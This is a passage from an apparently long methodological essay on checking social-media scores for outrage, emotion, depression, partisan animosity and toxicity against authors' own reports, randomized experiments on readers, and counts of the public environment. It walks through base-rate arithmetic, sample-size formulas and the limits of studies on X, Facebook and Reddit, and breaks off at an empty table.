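| 1 | 133 | 110 | 0.59 (0.14 to 1.04) | −0.13 |
| 2 | 200 | 190 | 0.58 (0.25 to 0.92) | −0.17 |
| 3 | the same 200 as in study 2 | 350 | 0.62 (0.27 to 0.93) | −0.06 |

In all three studies, observers saw more outrage than the authors reported. The differences in happiness were too small to distinguish from zero. In study 3, new observers saw study 2's tweets, so it is good evidence that observers' judgments are stable, but it adds no new authors.

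The observers' judgements of outrage did correlate with the authors' reports, so they were not just guessing. They resembled Team A, but with a weaker correlation and a much less regular error. For a later experiment on how people judge a whole network, Brady and colleagues selected tweets whose authors had reported almost no outrage, between 1.2 and 1.4 on average. Observers had overestimated one set of these by about 4 points and another by about 1.5. The researchers chose the sets for this contrast, so the numbers aren't typical, but subtracting 0.6 from every rating would still leave some authors badly misjudged.

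The average error of 0.6 is also specific to this mixture of tweets. Each observer saw 15 tweets that the classifier had marked as outraged and 15 marked as not outraged, with nothing in between. An ordinary feed has a different mixture, so its average error could be larger or smaller.

### Why authors and observers disagreed

A gap between two sets of ratings doesn't show which set is wrong. The authors may have felt more outrage than they admitted to a university research account. They may also have cooled down before replying. The messages went out quickly, but the typical reply took 106 minutes in study 1 and 25 minutes in study 2. If cooling down explained the gap, we would expect a larger one in study 1, where authors had about four times as long, but the gaps in the two studies were nearly identical. This is only weak evidence against cooling down, because the studies covered different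 topics and the intervals around the gaps are wide.

Observers may instead read too much into tweets. Observers who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was small (0.19 in the first two studies combined and 0.20 in the third). Brady and colleagues suggest that these people have seen a lot of outrage online and come to expect it. The result for happiness shows that observers weren't choosing higher numbers for everything.

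Observers may also have read the tweets correctly, with the tweets expressing more anger than their authors felt. People have reasons to exaggerate their outrage, since it attracts likes and shows loyalty to their side. The researchers found that authors' past rewards for outrage didn't predict the gap, which counts somewhat against this explanation. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate exaggeration by authors from over-reading by observers.

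Finally, the people who replied may be unusual. Only 12% of the users in study 1 and 19% in study 2 accepted messages from strangers, and of those the researchers could contact, 6% and 16% answered, or under 1% of all users in study 1 and about 3% in study 2. Brady and colleagues compared the people who answered with other users and found that they had expressed slightly less outrage in their past tweets and were no more extreme politically. But this comparison tells us less about their mood that day. People who were furious when they tweeted may have been less likely to answer the survey than people who dashed off an angry tweet without much feeling.

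Asking the authors how much outrage they meant to express would have narrowed this down. If an author felt a 3 but meant to express a 5, she exaggerated, and observers who saw a 5 read her correctly. If she meant to express a 3, they read too much into her post. For a platform that wants to know what authors feel, the score is too high in both cases, but better instructions to raters could fix only the over-reading.

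### What authors felt and what they put into the post

Bagdon and colleagues collected 7,200 posts from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland and asked them which emotion they had felt at the event behind each post and which emotion they had expressed in the post. For 1,440 of these posts, three readers each tried to infer the author's answers. The table uses F1, as in the experiments on emotions in event descriptions, but here on a scale from 0 to 1.

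| Emotion expressed | Posts where the main felt emotion was different | Agreement between readers (F1) | Agreement of a reader with the author (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Disgust | 15% | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Fear | 9% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Joy | 2% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Sadness | 7% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Surprise | 14% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Average | 10% | 0.57 | 0.47 |

In one post in ten, the main emotion the author expressed differed from the main one she had felt. Readers did much worse on those posts, with an F1 score 0.25 lower. The true share could be higher, because authors picked posts they remembered and described both emotions afterwards, and some may have changed their memory of the feeling to match what they wrote.

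When authors' posts differed from their feelings, the authors tended to leave out negative emotions and rarely added emotions they hadn't felt. This is the opposite of exaggerated outrage, but the two findings are compatible, because many of the posts in this study were personal and included photographs. People may prefer to look cheerful in such posts, while political Twitter rewards anger. So researchers can't assume that an error measured on one kind of post has the same direction on another.

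The last two columns of the table show that readers agreed with one another more than with the author for every emotion. A researcher who validated a score by having several raters label the same posts, and took their agreement with each other (0.57) as a measure of accuracy about authors, would overstate the true figure (0.47) by about a fifth. The overstatement is much larger for joy, because readers nearly always agree on what a joyful post looks like but the author often had something else in mind.

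Having more readers rate each post doesn't solve this. When Bagdon and colleagues took the majority vote of three readers, agreement with the author rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. A vote removes mistakes that only one reader makes, but it keeps the mistakes they share. Many of these seem to come from misunderstanding what happened to the author in the same way. The readers' descriptions of the event resembled each other's more than the author's. F1 was 0.34 on the quarter of posts where a reader's description was least like the author's, and 0.61 on the quarter where it was most like it.

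The researchers also trained models to predict the authors' labels. A model given the post reached 0.51, and one given the author's own description of the event instead of the post's text reached 0.60. So the post lacks some of what a rater needs, and a better language model can't recover it from the text alone. The voter in Post B, whom a man threatened at a polling station, knows whether she disliked his party before that morning, but her readers don't.

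### Better raters and finer labels

The *Mult²EMo* dataset relies on authors' memories. Users of Vent, a social network for talking about feelings, label each of their own comments with an emotion. In an older study, *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection*, Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez (2021) took 2,640 of these comments, 30 for each of 88 emotions, and asked five readers per comment to guess the label. Readers chose the author's exact emotion 11% of the time and the right one of nine broad categories 34% of the time. The 11% is better than it sounds, because random guessing among 88 emotions would be right about 1% of the time, and some emotions, such as "disappointed" and "upset", are hard to tell apart. The 34% is more worrying, because the categories are as broad as anger and happiness.

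The researchers also trained a model on millions of labels from Vent's authors. On the nine categories, it still matched readers' labels better than authors' labels (F1 of 0.471 against 0.395). We would expect this if a model learns how a typical sad comment reads, which is also roughly what readers know, but can't learn what made one author's sadness unusual. Part of the gap may instead arise because five readers could give a comment several different labels while its author gave only one, so the model had more chances to match a reader. Either way, training a model on authors' own labels doesn't guarantee that its scores are mainly about authors.

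The readers in these studies may have known too little about the people they were judging. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using a list of 27 emotions or "neutral". Three of the raters for each post shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models also rated the posts.

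| Raters | Share of their labels that the author had chosen | Share of the author's labels that they found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

People similar to the author were slightly better at identifying the author's emotions than other people were. The models did better than both groups, but only because they found more of the authors' emotions. The models' labels were no more likely to be right than those of similar people, and about six in ten named an emotion the author hadn't chosen. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were from 2024 or earlier. Current ones may well do better where the difficulty lies in reading the post.

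Some of the failures were on posts that would be hard for any model. One author introduced a pet dove with a smiley and the name of its species, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts were Reddit replies whose meaning depended on a conversation the raters couldn't see. Many authors chose "neutral" for posts with plainly emotional wording, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that emotional language need not reflect the author's internal state. But they asked authors what emotion the post expressed, not what they had felt, so the evidence shows a gap between expressed and perceived emotion and doesn't establish how close either was to the author's feeling.

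### Counting emotion words

Some researchers count positive and negative words instead of using raters. This method is practical for millions of posts, and it resembles the AAPA prompts that raised a post's rating for "emotion or exaggeration". Kross, Verduyn and colleagues challenged the assumption that people's emotion words reflect how they feel, which underlies this method, in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*. For a set of Facebook posts, they compared word counts with human raters' judgements of the positive and negative feeling in each post.

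An earlier study, *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015), compared word counts with a standard mood questionnaire for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means that the word counts account for about 4% of the differences in how people rank on the questionnaire, which is far too little to judge anyone by. The correlations stayed low even among people who said they often expressed their emotions on social media.

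A score that is useless for individuals may still help to describe a large group, because errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel out. The World Happiness Report (2022) describes two studies, in the United Kingdom and Austria, that checked emotional trends on social media against surveys of the public. Averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, so if raters score every author 0.6 too high, the average for a million authors is also 0.6 too high. A rise or fall over time would still be visible as long as the error stayed the same and the same sorts of people kept posting.

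### A questionnaire that is meant to be about the author

The clearest case of an intended author reading comes from depression research. The Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) is a questionnaire with 21 items, such as sadness, guilt and loss of energy. Respondents choose one of four answers to each, scored from 0 to 3. A research initiative called eRisk sets yearly tasks in which teams try to detect depression and other risks from what people write online. Between 2019 and 2021, Reddit users filled in the BDI-II for eRisk and consented to researchers using their posts. Teams then had to predict each user's answers from that user's posting history. The definition of depression, the prediction task and the answers used to check the predictions all concern the person who wrote the posts, as the author reading requires.

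In 2023, eRisk moved to ranking single sentences by their relevance to each symptom. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the final edition of this task, which used 17.5 million sentences from 9,000 users. A sentence is relevant only if it concerns the symptom and gives explicit information about the writer's own state. A general remark that low electrolytes can make people tired fails the second condition, while a complaint that even brushing one's teeth is exhausting meets it. Scores based on similarity to a questionnaire don't show whose state a sentence describes, and this rule addresses that weakness.

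Relevance does not measure severity, however. "I feel quite happy lately" counts as relevant to sadness because it indicates that the writer has little of it. A platform that mistook a high rank for a sign of depression would flag cheerful people. Three assessors, rather than the writers, decided which sentences were relevant, so the evidence is about what other people perceive, although the task is about the author.

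The assessors found this difficult. *DepreSym* (Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 21,580 sentences that a psychologist and two computer scientists judged for the 2023 task. On the first three symptoms, typical agreement between two assessors was only 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement rose to 0.55 after a meeting to settle doubtful cases, and was 0.58 over all 21 symptoms.

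More recent prompts still make the score about the author but can lose other information. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) describes each BDI-II item to the model in terms of the user, such as "how sad the user feels", which makes clear whose state it should estimate. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) has a model score all 21 items from a conversation. If the conversation contains no evidence about a symptom, the model must give it a 0 with a confidence of 0. On the questionnaire, a 0 for sadness means "I do not feel sad". Someone who never mentions her mood therefore gets the same score as someone who says she is fine, and only the confidence value distinguishes them. An analyst who adds up the scores without the confidence values will count unmentioned symptoms as absent.

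### When few authors have the attitude

Even a fairly accurate score can be wrong about most of the people it picks out. Suppose 5% of a platform's authors strongly support refusing to accept lost elections. The platform flags authors with a score that has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of those who hold the view, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 authors:

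| | Hold the view | Don't hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged authors, or 30%, hold the view. The false alarms outnumber the true cases because there are 19 times as many authors who could cause one. In general, if a share p of authors hold the view, the share of flagged authors who do is

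$$\frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})}$$

With the same sensitivity and specificity, 67% of flagged authors hold the view if one author in five holds it overall, and 7% do if one in a hundred holds it. To be right about 80% of the authors it flags when 5% hold the view, the platform could wrongly flag only 10 of the 950 who don't, which requires a specificity of about 99%.

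In *DepreSym*, all three assessors agreed that 11% of the sentences were relevant. GPT-4, which had the same instructions, found 93% of these, but it also marked a quarter of the other sentences as relevant. Of its 7,051 positive answers, 2,296 (33%) were correct. That figure rises to 56% if a sentence counts as relevant when at least two of the three assessors marked it. Pérez and colleagues propose using the model to discard irrelevant sentences and leaving the rest to people, because its negative answers were nearly always right.

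Search programs had already picked out these sentences as likely candidates, and true cases would be rarer among ordinary posts. Test sets of people can mislead in the same way. One of the eRisk tests in 2025 had 102 users with depression and 807 without, a prevalence of 11%. If a detector had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about half of the users it flagged in that test would have depression. On a platform with a prevalence of 5%, only about 30% would. A developer should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, estimate the prevalence among the people the platform will score, and use all three to calculate the share of flags that would be correct.

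### Acting on a person

Whether 30% is good enough depends on what the platform does to the other 70%. If it shows all 135 authors a link to information about how votes are counted, the 95 who didn't need it lose a few seconds, but if it restricts their accounts, it punishes those 95 people for a view they don't hold.

A second look helps only if it adds information. A moderator who rereads the same post is likely to make the same mistake as the model, for the same reason that readers in the emotion studies agreed with each other more than with the author. It is better to look at a second post. If the errors on two posts were independent, and the platform acted only on authors whose posts were both flagged, it would flag 32 of the 50 who hold the view and about 10 of the 950 who don't, so 77% of its flags would be right. In practice, the errors won't be independent, because someone who jokes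 about stolen elections in one post will joke about them in the next, and the score will be wrong about her both times. The platform could also ask the author, or give her a chance to answer before anything happens to her account.

Privacy is a problem even when the score is right. Someone who posts about her bad sleep has not agreed to let a company estimate how depressed she is, and an employer or a government could use that estimate to harm her. A wrong estimate can do the same harm, and she may never learn that it exists. Validation adds to the risk because researchers must collect information about authors' states to test a score against them. The better studies limited this risk. Brady and colleagues kept replies anonymous and removed three authors who asked not to take part. Bagdon and colleagues blurred faces, removed names and share their data only with researchers who request it,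 partly because the posts also describe people who never joined the study.

A platform can avoid creating a record about authors unless it needs one. To move a post down a feed, it needs only that post's score. If it never adds up the scores of everything an account has posted, nobody can later use the totals to list people whose opinions they disapprove of.

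## Testing a score as a prediction of its effect on readers

A platform usually moves a post down a feed because it expects the post to affect the people who see it. If the score is about the reader, it is a prediction of that effect. Testing this causal claim requires an experiment in which readers are randomly assigned to see the posts or not, and then answer the survey question themselves.

Comparing people who happened to see hostile posts with people who didn't isn't enough to show that the posts affect readers. Someone who already dislikes the other party tends to follow accounts that insult it, and the ranking algorithm then shows her more of the same. Dislike and exposure would therefore be correlated even if the posts had no effect. If researchers randomly assign who sees the posts, people with hostile tastes end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and any later difference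 between the groups comes from the posts or from luck.

### The effect of one post on one reader

The effect of a post p on a reader i is the difference between her answer if she sees the post and her answer if she doesn't:

$$\text{effect}_{i,p} = Y_i(\text{sees } p) - Y_i(\text{does not see } p)$$

Here Y is her answer to a survey question, such as the feeling thermometer. If she would rate the other party at 38 after seeing Post A, the campaign's joke about clowns, and at 40 without seeing it, the effect on her is −2. Nobody can observe this effect, because she either sees the post or doesn't. But if people are randomly assigned to see the post or not, the difference between the two groups' average answers estimates the average effect.

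The definition leaves the researcher to decide what to compare the post with, when to measure the effect, and which survey question to use. When a post disappears from a feed, another takes its place, and Post A will look more harmful compared with a recipe than with a worse insult. An effect measured after a minute may be gone in a week. The survey question also has to match the score. A feeling thermometer can test a score for partisan animosity, but testing a score for support for undemocratic practices requires the survey items about polling stations and lost elections.

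A score can be wrong about many individual readers and still be a useful prediction, as long as posts with higher scores have larger effects on average.

### Guesses about readers

Asking a rater how readers will react is much cheaper than measuring their reactions. The rater's guesses are only forecasts, but if they match the measured effects on a sample of posts, a platform could reasonably rely on them for other posts of the same kind.

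Researchers who know the subject well can also guess wrong. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers had predicted that the algorithm would pick angrier tweets but leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back. The algorithm did pick angrier tweets, but readers also felt angrier after reading them.

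The study could show this because, for every tweet, users separately rated the author's emotions and the emotions that the tweet made them feel. The table shows how much higher each rating was for the algorithm's tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Emotion | In the author, as judged by the reader | In the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |
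| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Anger, political tweets only | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The differences in readers' own emotions are about half as large. The two columns use different units, because each answer has its own spread, so this doesn't mean that half of an author's anger reaches the reader. But anyone who used the authors' apparent anger as a proxy for the readers' anger would have got the direction of the effect right and probably its size wrong. Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the questions about the tweets and got similar results, but they measured readers' feelings only by asking readers.

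After each political tweet, users also said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (0.08). These answers are better evidence than a rater's guess, but they still don't measure effects in the sense defined above. A reader who says that a tweet made her feel worse is comparing how she feels with how she would have felt without it, which she can't observe. The answers also can't simply be added up over a day's reading. Milli and colleagues point out that a few striking tweets may cause most of the change, and that the changes may not last.

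### The AAPA score on a prepared feed

Jia and colleagues ran experiments on readers. In their first study, they randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven conditions, six with differently arranged feeds of political posts and one with no feed. Participants then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. The human coders assigned the AAPA scores in this study. The table shows average partisan animosity in four of the conditions, on a scale where 100 is the coldest possible answer.

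| Feed | Partisan animosity |
|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 78.68 |
| Chronological | 73.63 |
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | 73.25 |
| No feed | 70.13 |

People whose feed had the high-scoring posts at the bottom reported 5.43 degrees less animosity than people whose feed was ranked by engagement, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.25). Jia and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant, as was the difference for the feed that replaced high-scoring posts with pro-democratic ones (d = 0.20). In their third study, with 558 new participants, they used GPT-4's scores instead of the coders', and the downranked feed again reduced animosity (d = 0.25). So GPT-4 could replace the coders for this purpose, which is more useful for a platform to know than that GPT-4's ratings agreed with theirs.

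However, readers with the chronological feed, which doesn't use a score, reported only 0.38 degrees more animosity than those with the downranked feed. A d of 0.25 for a difference of 5.43 degrees implies a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. If the seven groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, and two feeds with identical effects could easily differ by 4 degrees by chance. The study therefore can't show whether using the score reduces animosity more than just ending engagement ranking does. Perhaps engagement ranking had put the most polarizing posts at the top, and either change took them away. This comparison gives a platform that already has a chronological feed no evidence that the score would help.

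The group with no feed had the lowest average of the four, 3 degrees below the group with the downranked feed. That gap is also small enough to be luck. Either way, "reduced animosity" means reduced compared with the engagement feed, and the downranked feed may not have made anyone like the other party more than they did before reading it.

### People's own feeds on X

Piccardi and colleagues then ran the test in people's own feeds, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited X users in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension made no changes to anyone's feed for the first three days, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven.

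The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed AAPA posts (those expressing at least four of the eight attitudes) far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra AAPA posts. Participants rated their warmth toward the other party before the experiment and the day after it ended. They also answered short questions in the feed.

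All results below are differences from the control group on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals. They come from the 2024 version of the paper. The published abstract reports the same number of participants and a change of about two degrees in each direction in feelings toward the other party.

| Outcome | Fewer AAPA posts | More AAPA posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
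| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

This is the best evidence that AAPA posts, taken together, affect the people who read them. Seeing fewer of them made readers warmer and seeing more made readers colder, which is hard to explain unless the posts were responsible. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the intervals for warmth after the experiment are wide, so the true effect of seeing fewer AAPA posts could be 4 degrees or close to nothing.

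The effects on emotions seem to have been brief. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they were reading, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences in how often they later recalled feeling either emotion during the week. A platform that claims its score predicts anger should therefore state how long the effect lasts, because the evidence supports the claim only for the next few minutes.

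The change was also likely to matter for these participants. All of them identified with a party, and the researchers accepted only people whose feeds had at least 5% political or social content. About a quarter of the people they screened fell below that threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

### Six months on three platforms

Ten days is too short to show whether an effect lasts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the methods or to a control group with an unchanged feed. The final sample had 9,386 people.

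Researchers often call methods of this type bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide respond well to. Not all five methods fit that description. Two used classifiers to reorder posts by qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of them also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. The other three replaced or added posts. One brought in posts that defy stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, another brought in posts that a language model expected both parties to like, and the third inserted news from credible sources.

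On average, the five new feeds reduced hostility toward the other party by 0.027 standard deviations, on an index that combined feeling thermometers with questions about social distance. That is about a ninth of the effect in Jia and colleagues' experiments. The studies differ in almost every respect, but a platform shouldn't expect an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation on people who read their own feeds for months, partly on phones, where the extension couldn't change the feed.

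Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which they describe as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the experiment on X. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, not the gap, which can also shrink because people feel less warmly toward their own party.

The method that used a language model's predictions is the most relevant here because its score is about readers. The model predicted whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Of the five methods, only the one that also moved insults down and the one that added news significantly reduced polarization on their own. The lack of a significant effect from the prediction method isn't evidence that the model predicted badly, since the method started late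 and a real effect of this size would be easy to miss with 1,433 people. Even a clear reduction in polarization wouldn't have shown that the predictions were right, because they were about whether readers would value a post. To check them, researchers would have to ask Republicans and Democrats whether they valued the posts.

### From a whole feed to a single post

Jia and colleagues write that their model can estimate the impact of every post in a feed. The experiments tested a weaker claim, that a feed rearranged by score affects readers differently from one that isn't. This can be true even if many posts have the wrong score.

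Suppose a platform removes 100 high-scoring posts from a reader's feed over a week. Twenty are insults that would each have cooled her toward the other party by 0.1 degrees. The other 80 are angry reports, like the threatened voter's in Post B, that would have had no effect. She ends the week 2 degrees warmer toward that party than if she had seen the posts, so the experiment succeeds. But the score wrongly predicted an effect for 80 of the 100 posts, and removing only the insults would have worked just as well.

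The experiments on X allow a rough check of whether all AAPA posts have about the same effect. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which 10.6% were AAPA, so they would normally have seen about 117 AAPA posts during the seven-day intervention. The extension reduced this number by 91.2% in one experiment and increased it by 23.1% in the other.

| | Fewer AAPA posts | More AAPA posts |
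|---|---|---|
| Change in AAPA posts seen over the week | about −107 | about +27 |
| Change in warmth after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth lost per AAPA post | 0.020 degrees | 0.092 degrees |

Each added AAPA post seems to have had more than four times the effect of each removed one. The two numbers in the last row would be roughly equal if every AAPA post did the same amount of harm.

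Chance could account for this. Dividing the ends of the confidence intervals by the number of posts gives an effect per post of 0.001 to 0.038 degrees in one experiment and 0.006 to 0.18 in the other, so an effect of 0.03 degrees for every post would fit both. The number of posts is also uncertain. The extension inserted an average of 10.9 posts a day, or 76 over the week, but the exposure figures imply only 27 extra posts. If participants saw all 76, the effect of each added post falls to 0.033 degrees, less than twice that of each removed one. These are also averages over people with very different habits, since half the participants viewed fewer than 94 posts a day.

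The added posts might also really have been more powerful. The extension chose them from the 100 highest-scoring posts in the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, while a removed post needed only four of the eight attitudes and could have come from either side. Added posts were therefore probably more extreme and more likely to attack the party that the reader already disliked. They could also appear near the top of the feed, where people were more likely to read them. Finally, the two experiments started from the same amount of hostility and moved in opposite directions, and the first few insults added may matter more or less than the last few removed.

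Higher scores, partisanship or prominence could explain the difference. The first would count in the score's favour, while the other two would mean that the score leaves out something important. The experiment changed all three at once, so it can't separate their effects.

For the same reason, it can't show which of the eight attitudes matter. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw a higher proportion of posts with partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased evaluation of facts felt colder toward the other party at the end of the study. But the experiment randomized only how many AAPA posts people saw, not which attitudes the posts expressed. Two of these attitudes also tend to appear in the same posts, so an apparent effect of one may be due to the other.

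The data files that Saveski and Piccardi published with the study (2025) don't resolve this. They contain each participant's survey answers, but they give exposure to AAPA posts only as daily averages for each group and don't record which posts each participant saw.

### A test of the scores themselves

It might seem natural to test a post's score by showing the post to half of a group of readers and comparing the halves. The effects are far too small for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ degrees at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs about

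$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. In the experiment on X, the confidence intervals imply a σ of about 13 degrees once the analysis takes account of each person's answer before the experiment. If a post cools readers by 0.09 degrees, the higher of the two estimates above, the test needs over 300,000 people in each half. At 0.02 degrees, it needs about 7 million.

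Researchers can instead test posts in batches, chosen so that the score doesn't rise and fall with other features. For the AAPA score, the obvious feature to separate is heated language, which raised the score under the original prompts. This gives four kinds of post, with high or low scores and heated or calm language.

| | Calm | Heated |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses no AAPA attitude | An ordinary report on a budget vote | Post B, the voter's account of the threat |
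| Expresses an AAPA attitude | Post C, the proposal not to certify results | Post A, the joke about clowns |

Each participant would rate the other party, scroll through a feed that mixes 20 posts of one kind with ordinary ones, and rate the other party again immediately afterward and a week later. The 20 posts should occupy the same positions in every feed. They should also be drawn at random from a large pool for each participant, because if everyone saw the same 20, one memorable post might account for the result.

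If the attitudes in the posts affect readers, people who see the bottom row of posts will end up colder than people who see the top row. If heated language is responsible, the difference will be between the columns. Each comparison uses the whole sample, so detecting a 2-degree difference would take about 1,400 people, 700 on each side. Jia and colleagues' first study had nearly that many participants.

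A platform can run a better test on its live feed. Whenever the feed is about to show a scored post, the software holds it back in a small, random share of cases and records that it did so. The platform later asks a sample of users the survey question and fits an equation such as

$$\text{warmth} = a + b \times (\text{number of scored posts shown}) + c \times (\text{sum of their scores}) + \dots$$

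where the dots stand for the user's earlier warmth and for the number and total score of the posts that she could have seen. The coefficient b is the effect of seeing one more scored post whatever its score, and c is the additional effect of each point. If b is negative and c is zero, scored posts make people colder but the score can't tell which ones do it. A c clearly below zero is the evidence that the reader reading needs. The method assumes that holding a post back from one user doesn't change what another user feels.

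Both designs can test a recognisable kind of post, though neither can establish the effect of a particular post. A platform worried about hiding reports of intimidation can test 500 such reports as a separate batch to find out whether their scores predict their effect on readers. The batch should exclude any posts used in writing the prompt, because a prompt can work well on those and fail on new ones.

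### Readers who respond differently

The reworded survey question asks about each party's supporters separately, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Tests on readers should separate them by party for the same reason.

Readers clearly care whom a post attacks. Milli and colleagues built an alternative timeline from the tweets that users said they wanted to see. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own side than the engagement-based timeline, but about as much toward the other side. A "partisan animosity" score that doesn't record the target gives both kinds of tweet the same number, although readers evidently want less of only the first kind. Testing whether the two kinds also change readers' attitudes differently requires an experiment that varies the target.

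Both AAPA studies looked for differences between parties. Jia and colleagues found that their downranked feed worked for liberals and conservatives, and Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences by party. This offers only limited reassurance to a platform that fears favouring one side. The average effect of seeing fewer AAPA posts had a margin of error of about 2 degrees. The margin for a difference between Democrats and Republicans would be about 4 degrees, because each party's estimate uses only part of the sample and the errors in both add up. If the effect had been 4 degrees larger in one party than in the other, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

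These comparisons also concern whole feeds. Democrats and Republicans follow different accounts, so each party had different posts removed, and similar overall results don't show that the same post affects both parties equally. Testing that requires showing both parties the same posts. Researchers should choose the groups to compare in advance, because if they try enough groups, they will probably find an apparent difference by chance.

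### Toxic comments and leaving a discussion

Some scores are defined partly by a prediction about readers. Perspective, a widely used scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The adjectives describe the comment, but the part about leaving predicts what readers will do. Researchers can test that prediction by removing toxic comments and measuring whether people stay longer.

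*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports an experiment close to this, in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content at random for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. It had 742 participants, according to one of the researchers in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). People who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. If toxic content mainly drove people away, hiding it should have increased both.

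This counts against the idea that toxic posts make people leave a platform, at least within six weeks. It doesn't refute Perspective's definition, which is about leaving a discussion. Suppose someone posts an insult under a news story. The woman it is aimed at closes the thread and doesn't return, while ten other people stay to watch the argument or join in. Total time on the platform goes up, but the definition is still right about her. A proper test would hide toxic comments at random within threads and record whether each person already taking part posts there again. Researchers should report the results for the targets separately, because onlookers usually far outnumber them and would dominate the average.

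Anyone who repeats the experiment should also include a group for whom the extension hides the same number of harmless posts, because having less to read might itself shorten a visit.

The effect on time spent may also differ between platforms. In the six-month trial, the new feeds reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. In a summary for a general audience, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team says it doesn't know why. Most of the five methods promoted or added posts instead of removing toxic ones, so these numbers don't contradict the earlier result, but they suggest that a platform should run the test on its own users.

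Time spent is also only one of the outcomes people have in mind when they call a post toxic. A comment can hold someone's attention for an hour and leave her miserable. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hide posts above a toxicity threshold in much the same way, but measure the mental health of the 664 people in their study. A platform that hides toxic posts to protect its users' mental health would need this kind of evidence even if the score perfectly predicted who leaves a discussion.

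## Testing a score as a description of the public environment

Under the environment reading, a platform uses scores to describe the public talk that everyone has to live with, including people who never see the posts, such as a poll worker whom strangers accuse of fraud. An experiment on readers can't measure what hostile posts do to her. The description covers a collection of posts, perhaps everything that people in her county wrote or saw about the election in one week, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a way of turning thousands of scores into one number. The rule is part of the measure, because different rules can give very different numbers for the same posts.

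### Three ways to count

Suppose 1,000 people write 10,000 posts on a local forum in a week. Fifty of them are hostile and write 80 posts each, 40 of which insult the other party. Nobody else writes anything hostile. The forum favours posts that attract replies, so a hostile post gets 250 views on average and any other post gets 100.

| Rule | Calculation | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|
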